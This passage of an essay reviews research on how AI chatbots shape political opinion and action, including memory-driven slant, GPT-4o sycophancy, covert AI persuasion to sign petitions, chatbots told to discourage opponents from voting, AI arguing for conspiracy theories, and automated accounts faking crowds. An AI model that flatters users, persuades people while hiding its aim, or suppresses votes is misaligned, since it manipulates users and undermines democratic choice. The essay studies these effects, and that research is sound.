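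The extension sent every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two language models from different companies then rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side), with no label showing which answers had used memory.

The repetition was necessary because ChatGPT seldom gives exactly the same answer twice. Suppose two answers without memory differ by 0.5 points on average, while an answer with memory and one without differ by 0.6. Only the extra 0.1 points can be due to memory. In the audit, the extra difference was 0.12 SD, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

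That figure measures how far memory shifted the slant of the answers in either direction. A separate comparison found that answers moved an average of 0.10 SD, or about 0.08 points, towards the user's side. The same average would result if one answer in 12 moved one point that way and the rest stayed the same.

Some answers changed far more. A Democrat in the audit asked whom to support in Michigan's Senate race, saying that protecting democracy mattered most. The answer shown without memory was rated 0, while the one with memory was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. The two rating models found only two such open recommendations among 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Both came with memory on, but two cases are too few to show that memory was responsible. If half of the answers used memory and it made no difference, there would still be a one in four chance that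 both came from that half.

The project found no substantial difference in ChatGPT's sources or tone, so most of the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasise. These results are preliminary, and the numbers may change as the project refines its methods.

The audit measured answers, not whether anyone's opinion changed. The extension supplied the questions, so the audit doesn't show how often people ask them. Turning memory off may not have removed all personalisation, since a model often still has access to the user's name and approximate location. This could make the measured effect too small.

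Because the slant favours the user's existing side, it is more likely to reinforce opinions than to make people switch sides. A chatbot with memory can come to resemble its user a little more without the user choosing this, whereas people choose many of their like-minded contacts.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

Chatbots can also please users by praising their views or avoiding disagreement, a tendency known as sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. A recent experiment found no link between sycophancy in a chatbot and people becoming surer of what they already believe.

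Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had British participants talk aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for about ten minutes. Before and afterwards, participants rated feminism on a scale from 0 ("not gone far enough") to 10 ("gone too far"). One group talked to a model with no assigned stance. Two other groups each talked to a model told to maintain one of the two opposing positions if it reasonably could, though its instructions didn't tell it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI. The analysis covered 616 people.

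A second language model then read the 452 transcripts and judged whether GPT-4o had been sycophantic in each. Sycophancy included disagreeing so softly that the user's view went essentially unchallenged. In a test on 19 transcripts, the second model's judgements matched a human reader's 92% of the time.

Nearly all of the 452 conversations were sycophantic. Frantzi and colleagues found that sycophancy affected how people felt about the conversation but was not associated with whether their opinions changed. This is a weak test because there were so few non-sycophantic conversations for comparison. The researchers also chose GPT-4o partly because earlier studies had found it highly sycophantic, so other models may behave differently.

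A chatbot can be agreeable without supporting what the user believes. For example, it can praise someone's thoughtfulness while presenting evidence for the opposite view. Frantzi and colleagues warn that satisfied users may not notice the chatbot's influence.

Even a chatbot that always supported a user's position might have little effect on her if her friends mostly agree with her. In the earlier example based on Friedkin and Johnsen's model, an opposing adviser with the weight of one extra friend lowered the user's opinion from +0.72 to +0.62. A chatbot at +1 with the same weight would raise it only to about +0.75, because its position is closer to what she already hears.

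### Shifts without an instruction to persuade

In the feminism experiment, people who talked to GPT-4o became more favourable to feminism even when nobody had assigned it a stance. Both assigned stances moved people in the intended direction, but the pro-feminist one moved them further. Frantzi and colleagues think GPT-4o already leaned towards feminism after training, and that this made it better at arguing for that side.

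Memory moves answers towards each user's own side, so its effects on Democrats and Republicans would partly cancel out across the population. A built-in leaning from training would push all users in the same direction, so it could affect the overall balance of opinion differently. But the feminism result covers only one issue and one model, and doesn't show how many people crossed the middle of the scale.

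*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 4,088 Americans. Most discussed a group of proposals with one of six language models, while the rest talked to a model about travel. There were 65 proposals in total, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting rules and AI chatbots. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone, and they encouraged participants to treat the models as discussion partners.

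On the general political questions, 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10, counting movement in either direction. The 9.4 points on a 100-point scale in the British persuasion study is proportionally the same size, but it measures net movement towards the AI's stance. If half the participants moved up by one point and half moved down by one, the average individual change would be one point and the net movement would be zero.

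Some of the 0.94 points will also be ordinary variation in survey answers, and people can change their views without switching sides. Hewitt and colleagues describe the overall effects as modest compared with those of models instructed to persuade.

The researchers compared these shifts with results from deliberative polls, in which a representative group of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses an issue in small groups. Proposals that gained support in these polls also tended to gain support after conversations with AI. This pattern did not appear when people talked to the chatbot about travel instead.

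Deliberative polls had also narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, while the AI conversations left it almost unchanged. Opinions overall became slightly more spread out after the conversations, but the difference from the travel group could have been due to chance.

Participants usually had one conversation of about ten minutes, and the researchers again chose the subject. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when people discuss policy with an ordinary chatbot, but not how often they would start such a discussion themselves. The six models, each from a different company, showed no significant overall difference in how they affected people's views. Someone who switched from GPT-5 to Grok 4 would probably have been influenced in much the same way on these questions.

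## Whether AI moves people to act without changing their side

A Harris supporter who votes instead of staying at home helps her candidate without changing her mind, so a count of people who switched sides would not include her. If AI mostly affects people in this way, low rates of switching are a poor guide to how much it could change an election or a public debate. Platforms could raise turnout long before chatbots existed, without arguing for any candidate.

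### Facebook's election-day message

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, nearly every adult American who opened Facebook saw a message encouraging them to vote, with a link to local polling places, an "I Voted" button and a count of the users who had pressed it. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes the experiment behind the message. About 60 million people also saw up to six profile pictures of friends who had pressed the button. Another 611,000 saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message.

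The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. People who saw the message with their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to have voted than people who saw no message, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.72. The message without faces had no detectable effect. Neither version mentioned a party or candidate, so neither gave people a reason to change sides.

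An increase of 0.39 points among 6.3 million people is about 25,000 votes. The records came from states with about 40% of the country's registered voters, so the national figure would be about 60,000. That estimate excludes everyone the researchers couldn't match to a record. Bond and colleagues didn't assume that the message had worked equally well on all 60 million people who saw the faces, which would have meant about 234,000 votes.

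They estimated that another 280,000 people voted because their close friends had seen the message. They defined close friends as those who interacted most often on the site, and the average user had about ten. Each close friend who saw the message with faces raised a user's chance of voting by 0.224 percentage points. They found no sign that other Facebook friends affected voting.

The 280,000 estimate is much less certain than the effect of one friend. Because 98% of users saw the message with faces, hardly anyone had more than one or two close friends who didn't see it. The data therefore mostly compare people whose ten close friends all saw it with people with one close friend who didn't. To estimate the total, the researchers had to assume that each of the ten friends added the same amount. Even the effect of one friend wasn't far outside the range that chance would produce, which went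 up to 0.174 points.

*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a repeat of the experiment on the day of the 2012 presidential election. Most users could see both a banner and posts about friends who had voted, while 1% could see neither. Turnout was 74.08% in the first group and 73.91% in the second, a gap small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers adjusted for whether each person had voted in 2010, the estimated gap rose to 0.24 percentage points (0.03 to 0.44). Adjusting for past voting is a sensible way to reduce noise, but the result is fragile because it depends on that adjustment.

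Jones and colleagues estimated 270,000 extra votes in total, two-thirds of them through close friends. Some of the same researchers worked on both experiments, so the second isn't a fully independent check on the first. Still, similar results in two elections make a small effect on turnout quite likely.

A small effect could decide a close election if a platform showed the message to only one side. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. If the message raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points, showing it to about 224,000 supporters of one candidate and none of the other's would add about 537 votes. Facebook chose at random who saw the message in these experiments, so neither experiment shows that it has ever targeted only one side.

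### Petitions and donations after talking to an AI

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can get people to act on a cause as well as agree with it. It reports two experiments, run in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 British adults in total. Each participant was assigned one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. An AI then tried to persuade them to sign it, with instructions not to reveal that aim. The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average. A comparison group talked to an AI about a neutral subject, such as recycling.

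To sign the petition, people had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind it. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

| Action | Effect in the first experiment | Effect in the second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Directing charity money to the petition's organisation instead of elsewhere | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
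| Share of their own bonus that people donated | +4.9 points | Not tested |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised money (maximum 100) | +2.3 clicks | Not tested |

The researchers changed the instructions and some of the petitions for the second experiment, so its larger effect on signing doesn't show that AI became more persuasive in six months.

The conversation had less effect on donations, leading people to give an extra 8 pence on average from bonuses of between 50 pence and £4. The effect on clicking came partly from a petition about child poverty and was not statistically significant without it. Voting usually takes more effort than any of these actions, so we shouldn't expect a chatbot to raise turnout by 13 or 20 points.

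Some people may also have signed because they felt they were expected to. The comparison group could sign the same petitions, but hadn't just spent seven minutes hearing why they should. Giving a real name and email address makes this less likely than with a survey answer, but doesn't rule it out.

The effect on signing is more than 30 times Facebook's effect on voting in 2010, but Facebook reached people who hadn't agreed to a conversation. In the American campaign that Tadepalli describes, 1.7% of voters replied to a chatbot's text message. If a chatbot persuaded 13 to 20 more people to sign for every hundred who replied, it would gain only two or three extra signatures for every thousand people contacted. Facebook's message produced about four extra votes per thousand people, and votes are harder to get than signatures.

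### Were the people who signed the ones who changed their minds?

Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that the chatbots that changed attitudes most also collected the most signatures. We would expect them to if changing people's minds is what gets them to act. Across 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation in the first experiment, the correlation between the effects on attitudes and on signatures was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

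These correlations compare versions of the chatbot, so they can't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed. Suppose one version changes the minds of 20 people in 100 and another changes 10, and each produces 15 extra signatures. The first version changed more minds without producing more signatures, but all 15 of its extra signers could still be among the 20 people whose minds it changed, or none of them could.

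The correlations are also very uncertain. With 15 combinations, the result is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5, and with eight strategies the true correlation could be higher. The strategies in the second experiment were all fairly good at getting signatures, with effects of 16.2 to 23.7 points, which makes any relationship with attitudes harder to detect.

The researchers also split participants by whether they had supported the petition beforehand. Attitudes changed mainly among those who hadn't, while signing rose mainly among those who had. Supporters had less room to move up the attitude scale, but the researchers checked and concluded that this didn't explain the pattern. Most of the extra signatures therefore seem to have come from mobilising existing supporters. The analysis was exploratory, and it compared groups, so some individuals may well have changed their minds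 and then signed.

Facts also affected attitudes and actions differently. In the first experiment, telling the AI to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but signing rose by about 12 or 13 points either way. In the second, this approach was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures. Helping people make a specific plan to act got more signatures, and letting the AI choose from all the strategies got the most. The earlier British study of 707 issues found that fact-heavy instructions were the most persuasive, but that result may not apply to campaigns that want people to act.

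Of the eight strategies, the one that changed attitudes least raised support by only 0.02 SD, yet every strategy raised signing by at least 16 points. A study that measures only attitudes could therefore conclude that a chatbot had failed when it had moved many people to act. It could also wrongly conclude that a chatbot had succeeded, because a large change in attitudes doesn't guarantee that anyone will act.

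In Kalla's eight-week experiment, the covert chatbot argued against each person's existing view, so it wasn't designed to mobilise people behind what they already believed. A chatbot that encouraged its users' existing views might change even fewer minds but still lead more users to sign petitions, donate or vote.

### Encouraging supporters and discouraging opponents

In their American experiment, Lin and colleagues told each chatbot to persuade participants, and also to encourage its own candidate's supporters to vote and discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting. Participants rated their chance of voting from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

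The encouragement seems to have worked a little. Harris supporters rated their chance of voting 2.4 points higher after talking to the AI that favoured her, and Trump supporters rated theirs 2.6 points higher after talking to the one that favoured him. There was no sign that the discouragement worked. The average rating among people who talked to the opposing candidate's AI rose by 0.2 points in one group and 0.4 in the other, both too small to distinguish from zero. An average fall of more than about 0.7 points is unlikely, given the confidence intervals.

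However, every participant in this experiment discussed the election. If discussion alone makes people keener to vote, it could have hidden a small discouraging effect and produced some of the gain among supporters. Still, supporters of each candidate ended up about two points more likely to say they would vote after talking to the AI on their own side than after talking to the opposing one.

Many people could not become more certain of voting, since the typical participant was already 100% certain. The difference between the two chatbots was 5.2 points among Harris supporters who were less than certain, compared with 0.5 among those who were certain. The figures for Trump supporters were 4.0 and 0.8.

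In the Canadian and Polish experiments, Lin and colleagues told the chatbots not to try to influence whether opponents voted, so discouragement wasn't tested. Encouragement had mixed results. When the chatbots used their standard approach, supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski in Poland who talked to the AI backing him became 4.4 points more likely to say they would vote than those who talked to the opposing AI. The difference was not significant for supporters of Karol Nawrocki or of either Canadian candidate.

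Canadians who began below 100, the top of the scale, rated their chance of voting five or six points higher after talking to an AI on their own side. Some of this increase was probably regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually low answer to be followed by a higher one. Carney supporters who began at 100 dropped by about a point, but they could not go any higher.

About 40% of the change in the Americans' stated chance of voting remained when the researchers contacted them again more than a month later. This estimate comes from tracking each person's answers over time. Directly comparing the randomly assigned groups gave a similar estimate of the lasting effect, but it was too imprecise to rule out zero.

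It isn't clear that mobilisation mattered more than persuasion here. If people's ratings were accurate, the pro-Harris AI would have gained about 2.4 votes from every hundred Harris supporters. If it also won over about two in every hundred Trump supporters, the margin would have moved by about four votes per hundred, because each switch takes a vote from Trump and gives one to Harris. But outside an experiment, a campaign will find it much easier to get its own supporters to talk to its chatbot than its opponent's.

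### What people show online and what they do

People's online activity can change more than their offline behaviour. In the 2010 Facebook experiment, seeing friends' faces raised the share of users who pressed "I Voted" from 18.0% to 20.0%. This two-point rise was about five times the increase in actual voting. Some people may have pressed the button without voting, while others had voted anyway and were now more willing to announce it. Measuring turnout by button presses would therefore have overestimated the effect.

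Bond and colleagues found that users were slightly more likely to press the button when a Facebook friend who was not a close friend had seen the message, but these friends had no detectable effect on voting. Online acquaintances may therefore influence what people are willing to show more easily than what they do offline.

The petition results raise a similar problem, because a chatbot could mobilise thousands of people who already agree with a petition. Their signatures would be real, but the sudden increase wouldn't mean that public opinion had changed.

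### Accounts that don't represent people

Automated accounts can change the apparent size of a camp without affecting any real person. In the earlier example, camp A had 60 equally active users to camp B's 40. If someone who favours B adds 50 automated accounts that post just as often, A's share of posts drops from 60% to 40%. An observer who assumes that each account is a person will count 50 new supporters of B.

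Even without AI, one person can appear to be several people online. *Using impression data to improve models of online social influence* describes a five-day simulation of a social network in which researchers assigned one account each to 160 people and between four and eight each to another 40. Users weren't told that some people had several accounts. A fifth of the users therefore controlled between half and two-thirds of the accounts. The researchers also assigned users positions on political questions, so counting posts wouldn't have shown what the users themselves believed.

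Language models make this cheaper, because one operator can use them to write different posts for many accounts and answer people who reply. It then becomes harder to work out what real users think from the number of posts. Suppose camp A has 40% of all posts and an unknown share of the total is automated:

| Share of posts that are automated | A's share of human posts if the automated ones all support B | A's share of human posts if the automated ones all support A |
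|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| 10% | 44% | 33% |
| 20% | 50% | 25% |
| 33% | 60% | 10% |

If a third of the posts are automated, side A could have a clear majority of the human posts or hardly any of them. A researcher can't tell which without identifying the automated accounts, or at least knowing which side they favour.

Automated accounts can also distort measurements of switching. Suppose five of the 100 real users change sides, a rate of 5%. If the 50 automated accounts never switch, the measured rate falls to 3.3%. If their operator switches all 50, it rises to 37%. Studies of frequent posters could be especially prone to this distortion, since software can post steadily for years.

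These calculations show how automated accounts can change a count, but the experiments covered so far give only partial evidence of how such accounts affect real people. Some Twitter users followed back the unfamiliar accounts that Mosleh and colleagues ran, and in other experiments AI-written messages changed people's views on policy. A group of AI accounts could therefore plausibly gain followers and persuade some of them.

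None of these experiments put a large, coordinated group of AI accounts into a real public debate and measured how people responded. Such a group could make a majority feel outnumbered and fall silent, or encourage a minority to speak up, but this is a forecast. For it to come true, people would have to notice the apparent majority, believe it is real and change their behaviour because of it.

The Facebook experiment gives some reason to doubt the last step, at least for voting. A message with a count of users who said they had voted didn't detectably raise turnout unless it also showed friends' faces. A crowd of unfamiliar accounts may therefore have less influence than its size suggests. The comparison is loose, because Facebook's count showed how many people had voted, not which side was winning.

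Surveys can help show whether a change in the number of posts reflects a change in what people think, but only if real people answer them. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited participants through a paid survey service, but still excluded those who failed an automated check for bots.

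## What differs when the speaker is an AI and not a fellow user

Someone who learns how rarely people switch sides online might conclude that AI will persuade hardly anyone. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. Few users switch sides in polarised networks.
2. They stay put because they resist opposing arguments.
3. Arguments from an AI meet the same resistance.

The first is fairly safe if it refers to visible switching, since even the raw count from Egypt was only 5.9%. The other two are much less certain. People might stay put because they seldom hear a good argument, or because they would lose friends if they changed sides in public. A chatbot could address both problems by giving them good arguments in private.

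Even if all three premises were true, the network figures would probably overstate how much AI could change opinions. The few users who changed sides on vaccines had been exposed to months of news and conversations. An AI that met the same resistance would be one influence among many, so its own effect should be smaller than their combined effect.

### Three reasons why a user might not switch

For a switch to show up in a record of posts, a user has to meet a serious argument for the other side, change her mind and then say so. The visible rate of switching is therefore roughly:

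share who meet a serious argument × share of those who change their minds × share of those who say so in public

Suppose that everyone in one community encounters serious arguments, 2.5% change their minds, and all of them say so. In another, half of the users encounter such arguments, 20% of that half change their minds, and a quarter of those who change their minds say so. In both communities, 2.5% of users visibly switch sides. But if an AI put equally good arguments to everyone in private, it would persuade 2.5% of people in the first community and 20% in the second.

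There is good evidence that people resist opposing views. Many encounter such views, for instance in replies on r/news. When researchers paid Republicans to follow a liberal Twitter account, those Republicans became slightly more conservative.

People also hold on to false beliefs about science after reading corrections. Chan and Albarracín analysed 75 studies and found an average debunking effect of 0.11 SD, too small to distinguish from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) discuss this analysis in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* and dispute the conclusion that corrections fail.

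The debunking effect is also easy to misread. *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) explains that it compares the belief a correction removes with the belief that remains. If misinformation raised belief in a claim by 20 points and a correction then lowered it by 10, the debunking effect would be zero, even though the correction had removed half of the error. A result near zero therefore indicates partial resistance to correction.

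### Arguing with people who believe conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether facts could change the minds of people who believed conspiracy theories by having them argue with GPT-4 Turbo. These beliefs looked like an especially hard case because many psychologists thought that people held them to satisfy needs such as certainty or a sense of control, and that facts would therefore make little difference.

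Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The AI then tried to refute their reasons over three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes. A comparison group talked to it about an unrelated topic. Belief fell 16.8 points further than in the comparison group in the first experiment and 12.3 points further in the second. In the first experiment, 27.4% of those who argued with the AI ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the comparison group, and the effect had not measurably faded two months later.

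A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a collection of scientists' comments on the study. The AI therefore doesn't seem to have persuaded people by making things up.

The exact figures come from the original version of the study, which had errors, but the main finding looks sound. In 2026 the journal *Science* published a formal warning, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, in which Phelan wrote that the published analysis did not apply the screening rules as the article described them, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Corrected data appeared in September 2026 as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers, and the fall in belief is still about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that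 found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

### What made the conversations work

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), by the same three researchers, reports two later experiments with 2,193 American believers on why these conversations work. The researchers removed one feature of the conversation at a time and checked whether belief still fell. The last column of the table shows how many people who began above the midpoint, on the "true" side, ended on the "false" side.

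| What the AI did | Fall in belief | Crossed to the "false" side |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: full conversation | 10.9 points | 16.5% |
| First experiment: no facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 points | 5.7% |
| Second experiment: full conversation | 14.6 points | 23.1% |
| Second experiment: one written message | 11.8 points | 16.8% |
| Second experiment: unrelated conversation | 1.4 points | 1.5% |

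The effect clearly weakened only when the AI did not use facts and reasoning. Belief still fell by about as much when the AI wrote half as many words, when it tried to inform people but not persuade them, and when the researchers presented the conversation as a debate.

In the version without facts, the AI still discussed the theory and told people it was false, but belief fell only about a third as far. This helps to answer the objection that people soften a belief simply because they have been made to think about it or want to please the researchers.

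These results suggest that the speaker's identity matters less than what the reply says. Costello and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their beliefs about as much as people who knew they were talking to an AI. They suggest that humans might do as well if they could supply comparable evidence. Few forum users could, because each believer has different reasons and a good answer takes specialist knowledge. This seriously weakens the premise that people stay on the same side because they resist arguments. Perhaps most of the arguments they meet online don't address their reasons.

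Participants also reported how many arguments against their theory they had heard and whether they had discussed it with people who disagreed. If people believed these theories only because they had never heard the other side, those with the most exposure should have changed their minds least. Exposure made no detectable difference to how much people changed their minds, but the measure is crude because someone can hear many arguments without hearing the one that addresses their reasons for believing.

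People who considered the earlier counterarguments weak moved less, by about 3.5 points for each standard deviation on that question. They may have been harder to persuade, or may have examined the evidence more carefully than most.

An AI that gives specific answers to a person's reasons could therefore persuade more people than the network findings suggest, though one that only adds opposing posts to a feed probably wouldn't. Even a well-informed chatbot can persuade people only if they raise the subject, which may have happened rarely in the eight-week covert experiment.

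Evidence also settles factual claims more easily than disputes about values. A person who learns that an odd detail in a moon landing photograph has an innocent explanation has less reason to think the landing was faked, but no comparable fact would settle how much a country should tax its richest citizens.

### The cost of being seen to switch

A person who has changed her mind may keep posting what her friends expect. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification. Econlib's *The prevalence of preference falsification* explains the term as publicly expressing a preference that differs from the one you would express without social pressure. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used the idea to explain why some revolutions surprise almost everyone. People who dislike their government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak. If the opposition appears to grow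 slightly, many of them may start to oppose the government openly at once.

In an invented example, ten forum members privately reject their group's position but keep repeating it in public. Each will speak out once enough others have, and the numbers they need are 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first person speaks and the second follows, but the other eight stay silent because each is waiting for at least three people to speak first.

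Now suppose a chatbot reassures one of the people waiting for three others to speak first, so that she needs only two. She speaks, and the other seven follow one by one. Counting posts would show eight new switchers, although nobody had changed their mind.

Kuran wrote about governments that people had reason to fear, but supporters of American parties also worry about how their own side will react. *Overestimating the Social Costs of Political Belief Change* reports ten studies, with 4,535 participants in total, in which people predicted how fellow Democrats or Republicans would respond if they departed from the party's usual view, for example if a Democrat became more conservative on gun ownership. On average, they expected a reaction 0.87 standard deviations harsher than the one they would have received. If expectations and reactions follow a bell curve, the typical expectation was harsher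 than about four-fifths of the real reactions.

People who expected a harsher response were also more likely to keep quiet, though this doesn't prove that the fear silenced them. According to Kellogg Insight's *Bucking the Party Line May Not Be as Perilous as People Think*, some backlash is real, but Trevor Spelman, one of the researchers, calls the fear "often significantly overblown". The article comes from the university where he works.

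Social pressure probably isn't the main reason for low rates of switching. Survey answers are private, yet only about 10% of Americans in Pew's survey had changed party. If many people were secretly on the other side, more of them should have shown up in private surveys.

### A private conversation and a public thread

When someone starts to give way in a public thread, her allies can see it and may join in to defend the position she is about to abandon. A conversation with a chatbot is usually private, so she can ask a naive question or concede a point without her allies finding out.

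People sometimes change their minds even in front of an audience. Posters on r/ChangeMyView often announce that they have, but other members welcome this, while members of most political groups expect loyalty.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues asked participants how many of the people close to them agreed with their conspiracy theory. They found no clear sign that the AI was less effective when more friends agreed. In the quarter of participants with the most agreement around them, the conversation lowered belief by 7.3 points compared with an unrelated one, while the average effect was 13.1 points. Friends' agreement may therefore reduce the AI's effect, but the experiment was too small to confirm this. Nobody checked whether the people who changed their minds later told those friends.

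An AI can change what people believe without changing what they say publicly to the same degree. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. The AI argued for the theory with some participants and against it with others, and it changed average belief substantially in both directions. Arguing against the theory also had a large effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote, but arguing for it had little.

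People may have been embarrassed to promote a conspiracy theory even when they had started to find it plausible. Nobody was going to read these posts, so a real audience might have made them even more cautious.

A chatbot could also make it easier to voice stigmatised opinions, because it can supply respectable reasons for them whenever someone asks. The paper *Justifying dissent* argues that giving such a reason reduces the social disapproval people face. If someone can point to a study that supports her position, listeners can't be sure that she holds it out of prejudice.

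The network findings therefore probably understate AI's influence on private opinion, which includes votes because ballots are secret. They may be more accurate for public debate, since a person persuaded in private can go on posting as before. The exception would be a sudden cascade of the kind Kuran describes, which would be hard to predict from past rates of switching.

### When the chatbot seems to belong to the other party

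On a political forum, people usually know which side their opponent is on, which puts the opponent at a disadvantage. Chatbots in most experiments don't have this disadvantage, because many people have no firm opinion about an AI's politics. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested what happens when people have a reason to distrust the chatbot.

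The researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists about at least one of six subjects. Some believed, for example, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, and others that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant rated their agreement with the belief from 0 to 4, then had three rounds of conversation with ChatGPT. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view and not to invent evidence.

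Before the conversation, the researchers randomly divided participants into four equal groups:

- One group saw no message.
- Another read a general warning that AI systems can be biased.
- A third read that ChatGPT's training material favoured the party they opposed.
- The fourth read the same message, plus true details that linked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party. These included political donations and a photograph of Altman with Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

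Agreement with the original belief fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no message. It fell by 0.93 after the shorter message about the opposing party and by 0.86 after the longer one, so the messages cut persuasion by 23% and 28%. The 28% figure could plausibly be from 16% to 40%. The general warning had no detectable effect, which suggests people were reacting to the party and not to doubts about AI.

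The longer message also reduced the share of complete reversals. Without a message, 34.4% of people went from at least moderate agreement to no agreement, or to choosing the economists' position, compared with 22.1% with the longer message.

The true reduction may be larger than 28%, because some participants would have given a lower answer the second time even without the persuasive conversation. The experiment included only people who began with at least moderate agreement, and it had no group that skipped the conversation. If this accounted for 0.2 points of the drop in every group, the effect of persuasion fell from 1.00 to 0.66 points, a reduction of 34%.

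DiGiuseppe and Robison then used a language model to compare the conversations. People who had seen the longer message wrote more and argued back more, as the third premise predicts. The message worked about equally well on strong and weak party supporters, and on people who said they knew a lot or a little about the subject. It also made people less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again, so distrust could lead people to hear a chatbot's arguments less often as well as find them less persuasive.

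*Just the Facts* doesn't rule out a 28% reduction, although its result seems to point the other way. Belief fell by 9.1 points when Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, compared with 10.9 in the standard version, a gap that could be due to chance. But a 28% reduction would be only about three points, and they could easily have missed it because their experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points. An AI that admits it wants to persuade also differs from one that seems to work for the other party.

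Trust had a modest effect in the conspiracy experiments. Across three of them, belief fell by about two points more for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. Among people with fairly low trust, it still fell by 10.7 points. People's existing views on a subject can also affect whether they believe a chatbot. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) asked Americans to check climate claims with ChatGPT. Those who already accepted the scientific consensus tended to find its answers more credible.

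A chatbot with a reputation for favouring one party would therefore face some of the resistance that fellow users face, and the network findings would be a better guide to its influence. They would probably still understate it, since more than a fifth of participants reversed their view even after the stronger message. But few people base their identity on what they believe about trade deficits, and a reputation for bias might reduce a chatbot's persuasiveness more on a subject that divides the parties more sharply. The reduction could also differ between parties, because Republicans who had seen no message were already more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against them.

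### Settled conflicts and new issues

Beliefs tied to a party can change. In the original 2024 results, conversations with AI reduced belief in theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election by 10.6 points, somewhat less than the average for all theories. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) found, in two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed such claims, that AI conversations lowered their confidence more than telling them the claim was wrong. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues, 2026) also found that Republicans responded to evidence on this subject.

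A Republican can stop believing that the election was stolen without leaving the party. X's algorithm likewise changed some political views but had no significant effect on party identity, and the chatbots that Lin and colleagues tested changed Americans' views of presidential candidates less than their views on drug policy. The network findings are probably most accurate about questions where changing sides would mean giving up an allegiance.

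The importance of a belief may protect it from change more than confidence does. In the 2024 study by Costello and colleagues, the effect shrank to 5.8 points among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world. In the later experiments, belief fell by 9.8 points for important beliefs and 14.7 for others, though this gap could be due to chance. People's initial confidence made no clear difference in those experiments. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, the people who were surest of election fraud changed their views most, perhaps partly because their views had the most room to change.

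Most people have no opinion yet on a new issue, so counting those who switch sides misses most of the change in opinion. Suppose 1,000 people hear about a new proposal, and 100 support it, 100 oppose it and 800 have no view. If an AI persuades a tenth of the undecided to support it, the number of supporters rises from 100 to 180, and their share of those with an opinion rises from half to 64%, without anyone switching sides.

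On an old issue with 480 people on each side and 40 undecided, winning over a tenth of the undecided adds only four supporters. The AI would have to convert 38 opponents to have the same effect on the 80-person gap between the two sides.

The participants in Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' experiments come closest to being people without a side, because they were all unsure about the theory they discussed. The AI could persuade them in either direction, so it didn't need to be right. Being right did help in some ways, though. Arguing against a theory produced more very large changes of belief, and arguing for one became much less effective when the AI was told to use only accurate information. Later corrections also reversed the effect of the arguments for a theory. People who form an opinion quickly may give it up just as quickly if someone rebuts the arguments they heard.

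Being unsure about an old conspiracy theory is different from hearing about a policy for the first time. None of these experiments followed a new political issue from its first appearance until the parties had taken sides. If AI influenced which side people joined during that period, a later study of the network could find two camps with hardly anyone switching between them, and no evidence of how the camps had formed.
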